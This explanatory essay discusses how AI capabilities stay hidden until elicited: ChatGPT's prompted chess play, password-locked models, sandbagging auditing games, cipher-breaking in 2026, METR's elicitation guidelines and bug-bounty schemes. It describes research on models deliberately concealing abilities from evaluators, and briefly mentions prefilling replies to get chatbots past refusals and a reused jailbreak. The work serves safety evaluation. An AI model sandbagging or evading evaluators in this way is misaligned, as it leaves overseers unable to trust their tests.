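*Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academics report AI capabilities, overstates METR's result when it cites the experiment as evidence that differences in elicitation are much larger than differences between models. The largest effect of elicitation in the experiment was about equal to the difference between two models. *Frontier Lag* argues more convincingly that a score published without the prompts and tools that produced it describes the test set-up more than the model.

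### ChatGPT's hidden chess

A case from 2023 shows how much a prompt can change a model's performance at a single skill. People had been posting videos of ChatGPT making illegal chess moves. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, an online post, reported that the GPT-3.5 version played quite well with a prompt from a comment on Hacker News, a technology forum. The prompt instructed the model to act as a grandmaster and reply only with its next move. Before each move, the user pasted in the full record of the game so far.

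With this prompt, the model usually played legally for the first 20 to 30 moves. It checkmated the post's writer on move 19 after a deliberately strange opening that it was unlikely to have memorised, and it beat the weakest level of a chess program on move 22. Against the next level, it was ahead by two queens and a rook when it tried to capture its own queen on move 33. In ordinary conversation, it could no longer produce a legal move by move 8 in one game and by move 14 in another.

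The writer estimated its strength with the prompt at about 1000 on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare results. The scale predicts a player's average score against an opponent, counting a draw as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A player rated 1000 should score about 1 percent against one rated 1800. The writer later added that a related model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, played at 1800 to 2000 with the right prompt. A reader rated around 1900 lost to it more often than not, but then played a closed, unusual opening and found the model no stronger than the older one. Another reader moved their king to the middle of the board. The model did the same and was checkmated on move nine.

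The contrast between GPT-3.5 losing track of the rules on move 8 and winning a complete game is hard to attribute to luck, although six recorded games are not a controlled study and the ratings are guesses. The higher rating is weaker evidence of hidden ability because it belongs to a different model. The post suggests that the full game record made the difference because it resembles the records in the model's training data, but nobody tested the record and the grandmaster role separately. GPT-4 could often play legally without the prompt, so, as with step-by-step prompting, a newer model needed less help to show its ability.

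OpenAI had no particular reason to look for chess skill, and the skill is harmless. But an evaluator who tested for a dangerous ability only through ordinary conversation could miss it in the same way, and there would be no videos of the model's failures to prompt anyone to look again.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

Natural examples like this one are rare, and nobody knows how much ability remains undiscovered in the models involved. Researchers can avoid both problems by making models whose hidden abilities they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer as well as they could when a prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

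The locked models wrote programs, solved math problems, explained errors in code and answered multiple-choice questions. Most had about 7 billion weights, and on the first three tasks they imitated a model with 1 billion. On those tasks, fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model much less to learn from than a complete solution. Training on one subject often unlocked others, sometimes even when each subject had its own password.

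The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the answers came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but usually stayed well below its own best, however many examples it was given. This is a problem for evaluators testing for abilities beyond those of the people or models that write the examples. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for some dangerous skills partly by training it on answers from an earlier Claude.

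They also tried a method that needs no good examples. The model makes many attempts, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training reinforces the right ones. This recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining errors. It worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model was imitating the 1-billion-weight model, because the locked model hardly ever produced a correct solution to reinforce.

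Good examples are also hard to choose in advance. OpenAI's 2021 math experiments suggest that an evaluator who fine-tuned GPT-3 on final answers alone would have missed what it could do when it wrote out the steps.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that real hidden abilities may be harder to recover than the ones in their experiments. Their models had recently been trained to perform each task at full strength, which may have made the ability easier to recover. When they trained very small models from scratch with the lock in place, unlocking took two to four times as many examples. The experiments also covered only abilities that some prompt could bring out, not those that depend on new tools or extensive further training.

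It is harder to find out whether a model is hiding anything at all. Evaluators call concealing abilities during a test "sandbagging". In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest between two small teams at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One team prepared five versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Two had password locks and scored at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when given the password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as changing languages or using too many double negatives.

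In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their internal states. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three honest ones. It then had another 80 hours, in which it could also fine-tune the models. It found the sandbagging model it had missed but still misclassified three of the five.

The team did worse than chance at identifying sandbagging models, but it found a method that recovers hidden ability. Training on one correct answer to a test question restored full performance in every sandbagging model. Honest models sometimes improved too, which made it hard to tell which models had been sandbagging. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could become can use the higher score without settling that question.

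Training the model on tasks where it was not sandbagging, or training it not to refuse, did not restore its performance. An evaluator who suspects a model of hiding its hacking skill therefore has to train it on hacking, and cannot do the same for an ability nobody has thought of. The locked models may also have been easier to unlock than a model that hides an ability for its own reasons.

Researchers have since made the hidden abilities of password-locked models harder to recover. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a model trained so that its internal state, as well as its answers, changes when the password is missing. The researchers needed an honest version of the model for comparison, but they didn't use the password to get one, because an evaluator who had it would not need to search for the hidden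 ability. Instead, they supplied the opening of the model's reply, a technique also used to get chatbots past the first few words of a refusal. This recovers part of the hidden ability without any training.

### Old ciphers, autumn 2026

In September and October 2026, people with general-purpose chatbots began solving historical ciphers that had defeated experts for decades or centuries. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report published in The Straits Times, describes how the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode, in six hours, an 1809 letter written in cipher on Napoleon's orders. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

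Other reports from the same weeks are similar. According to Begeek's *Enigma : l’IA fait tomber deux messages historiques* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic helped break two messages from Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, partly by reproducing how the machine worked, and seven messages remained unbroken. Schneier (2026) reported in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, although a reader linked to an attempted refutation.

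No developer or institute appears to have published a test of the ability to solve ciphers before the models' release. But this surprise differs from step-by-step prompting because the reports do not credit any new technique. The users seem to have given the models a problem and let them work. Schneier, a security expert, thought the result fitted his earlier writing on AI and mathematics, which said that AI is good at tasks involving a lot of searching and testing. Evaluators had measured the underlying skills, such as programming, mathematics and long computer tasks, but not what someone might do with them.

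The timing also suggests that newer models had gained an ability, not that users had overlooked it in older ones. Running models from a year earlier on the same ciphers, with the same tools and time, would show which is true. If the older models failed, there was no long-standing elicitation gap, and evaluators had just not tested this use.

Von Hippel's idea of "sticky" information helps explain why outsiders found it. Hobbyists and historians had the unsolved messages, knew their background and could recognise a plausible solution. A laboratory could have collected all this, but it had little reason to. Many harmful uses would also depend on specialist knowledge, which is why evaluators bring in biologists and security experts, though they cannot bring in someone from every field.

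### Safety margins and re-testing

Since evaluators cannot know the size of the gap, some developers act before a test shows clear danger. Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer", which sets the warning level below the dangerous level. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10 percent of its attempts, and reached the warning threshold if it passed half the tasks. If there were 20 tasks, a model that succeeded once in ten attempts at ten of them, and never at the others, would reach the threshold with an overall success rate of 5 percent.

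Lowering the pass mark on a test gives evaluators a safety margin for abilities that show up now and then, but it does not help with an ability that never appears without the right prompt. In ordinary conversation, GPT-3.5 failed to complete a legal game of chess in both recorded attempts, and a pass mark of one game in ten would not have revealed that it could win one. The variety of the evaluators' attempts therefore matters more than the size of the safety margin.

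In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) sets out how to make those attempts. Evaluators first fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and let it reason in steps. They then practise on one set of tasks, fixing whatever goes wrong, before running a separate set for the final score. METR divides the failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have little to do with ability and an easy general fix. Examples are software bugs, badly formatted answers and refusals. Evaluators should fix these even during the final test, or count the attempt as a success.
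- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. Evaluators should try to overcome them in practice but leave those that appear in the final test.
- Trade-offs have a fix that helps on one task and may hurt on another. A model that checks every step may run out of time, for instance. Evaluators can fix these during the final test or treat them as real failures after a reasonable effort in practice.

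METR counts refusals as spurious failures because a little fine-tuning removes them. Its minimum requirements also include chain-of-thought reasoning, which players had used as a trick less than four years earlier. A checklist like this lets evaluators benefit from every known technique, but it cannot include techniques that are not yet known. Evaluators can recognize a failure as spurious only if they know how to fix it, so GPT-3's bad arithmetic would have looked like a real failure in early 2020.

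At the end of the evaluation, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. METR would like another team to try to beat the result, and someone to compare the forecast with what the model can do later. These checks would test whether the margin was large enough. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation using this method.

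Based on the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues also recommend that developers train the model on correct answers to the kind of question in the test before relying on a score. For open-weight models, developers can also run worst-case fine-tuning tests, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

Testing has to continue after release because techniques keep improving. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, the safety organisation Redwood Research suggests estimating danger by having a capable team play the attacker. It doubts that any team could stand in for the entire research community, which may find much better methods over several years. A developer can instead forecast the improvements, then apply new methods to a fixed copy of the system to see whether the forecast still holds. If the system proves more dangerous than expected, the developer can restrict a closed model's features or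 monitor how people use it, but with an open-weight model it can only warn people and plan its next release more carefully.

### When models outgrow the tests

These methods all require a test hard enough to show an improvement. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used for the original measurements took people eight hours or less.

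Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models go from one-hour to eight-hour tasks in less than a year. On new, harder tasks whose answers a program could check, the best public models had reached 27 hours. The full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

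Anticipating what a model can do is hard partly for practical reasons. To set the difficulty of a 27-hour task, METR needs skilled people to spend several working days on it, and it needs many such tasks. If a model almost always passes a shorter test, evaluators can learn little from it about how much a new prompt or tool would add, because the score can hardly rise.

Evaluators will try fewer prompts when they test models on work that depends on judgment, because a program cannot mark it and experts have to read it. An evaluator can try hundreds of prompts overnight on a math test, but each additional prompt for research proposals means more reading. METR also tested models on work that depends on judgment by asking them to design new evaluations and score philosophical arguments. Its staff judged none of the models' evaluations useful, and the models scored arguments less well than people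 did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

### Learning from the people who find things

Companies can also narrow the gap by hearing about discoveries sooner. They can pay bounties to people who report flaws, as software companies have long done. They can invite the public to attack a model in a competition and record every attempt. They can also offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue people or close their accounts if they test systems in good faith and follow agreed rules. Without that promise, even a careful tester who gets a model to produce harmful text may be breaking the company's terms of use.

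In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies are far behind software security in handling reports from outsiders. They recommend standard forms for describing a flaw, disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and legally protect testers, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system would matter because flaws often spread beyond one product, as the reused DeepSeek jailbreak did.

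Bounties suit jailbreak prompts particularly well, because payment gives people who hide their prompts from developers a reason to report them. Some will still withhold a prompt that works, since it may be worth more to them than the bounty. Competitions avoid part of this problem by collecting failed and successful attempts together, although entrants look for whatever the organisers reward. Having both kinds of attempt also lets researchers calculate a success rate instead of counting only the screenshots people choose to post.

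Most of the amateur techniques in earlier sections would not have qualified for a bounty. A player who got Holo to explain a sum had found a better way to use the model, not a flaw in it, and had no reason to report it. The posts were already public, but OpenAI had nobody who read them, saw that they might matter and ran a controlled test. Testing matters as much as reading, because forums also spread techniques that do nothing.

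Nobody seems to have measured how much earlier developers learn of discoveries when they offer bounties or legal protection. The case for these schemes rests on experience in software security and on outsiders having found jailbreaks that developers missed. This evidence is reasonable support for using the schemes to find jailbreaks, but weaker for expecting them to reveal unknown abilities.

### How much outsiders will still find

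Most community techniques add little, which is one reason to worry less. METR tried to improve GPT-4 significantly and failed, which is direct evidence for this, although from only one team and one model. Repeating layers also produced only small gains, and some forum tricks failed when tested. However, the average gain is a poor guide to safety, because one large discovery, such as step-by-step prompting, can matter more than many small ones.

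Laboratories might also automate the trial and error that hobbyists do by hand. Some evidence suggests that this works once people have decided what to search. Sakana AI's automated search improved on a standard merging recipe, and the models that broke old ciphers were good at this kind of repeated testing. But hobbyists had already made merging popular. METR found that no AI-designed evaluation was useful, which is a reason to doubt that models could yet choose which abilities to look for, though they might improve quickly. No published example seems to show an automated search finding an important way of using a model before its users did.

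Outsiders cannot experiment with a model that a laboratory keeps to itself, so its employees are the only users. As users in von Hippel's sense, they may discover a good deal, but they have a narrower range of needs than the public and no obligation to publish. Bounties and forums don't help with such a model unless the company gives selected outsiders access.

Even invited evaluators may be unable to publish the evidence behind their findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR extensive access and let it publish its main conclusions about risk, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. It let METR say which findings depended on the missing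 material, but readers cannot check that material themselves.
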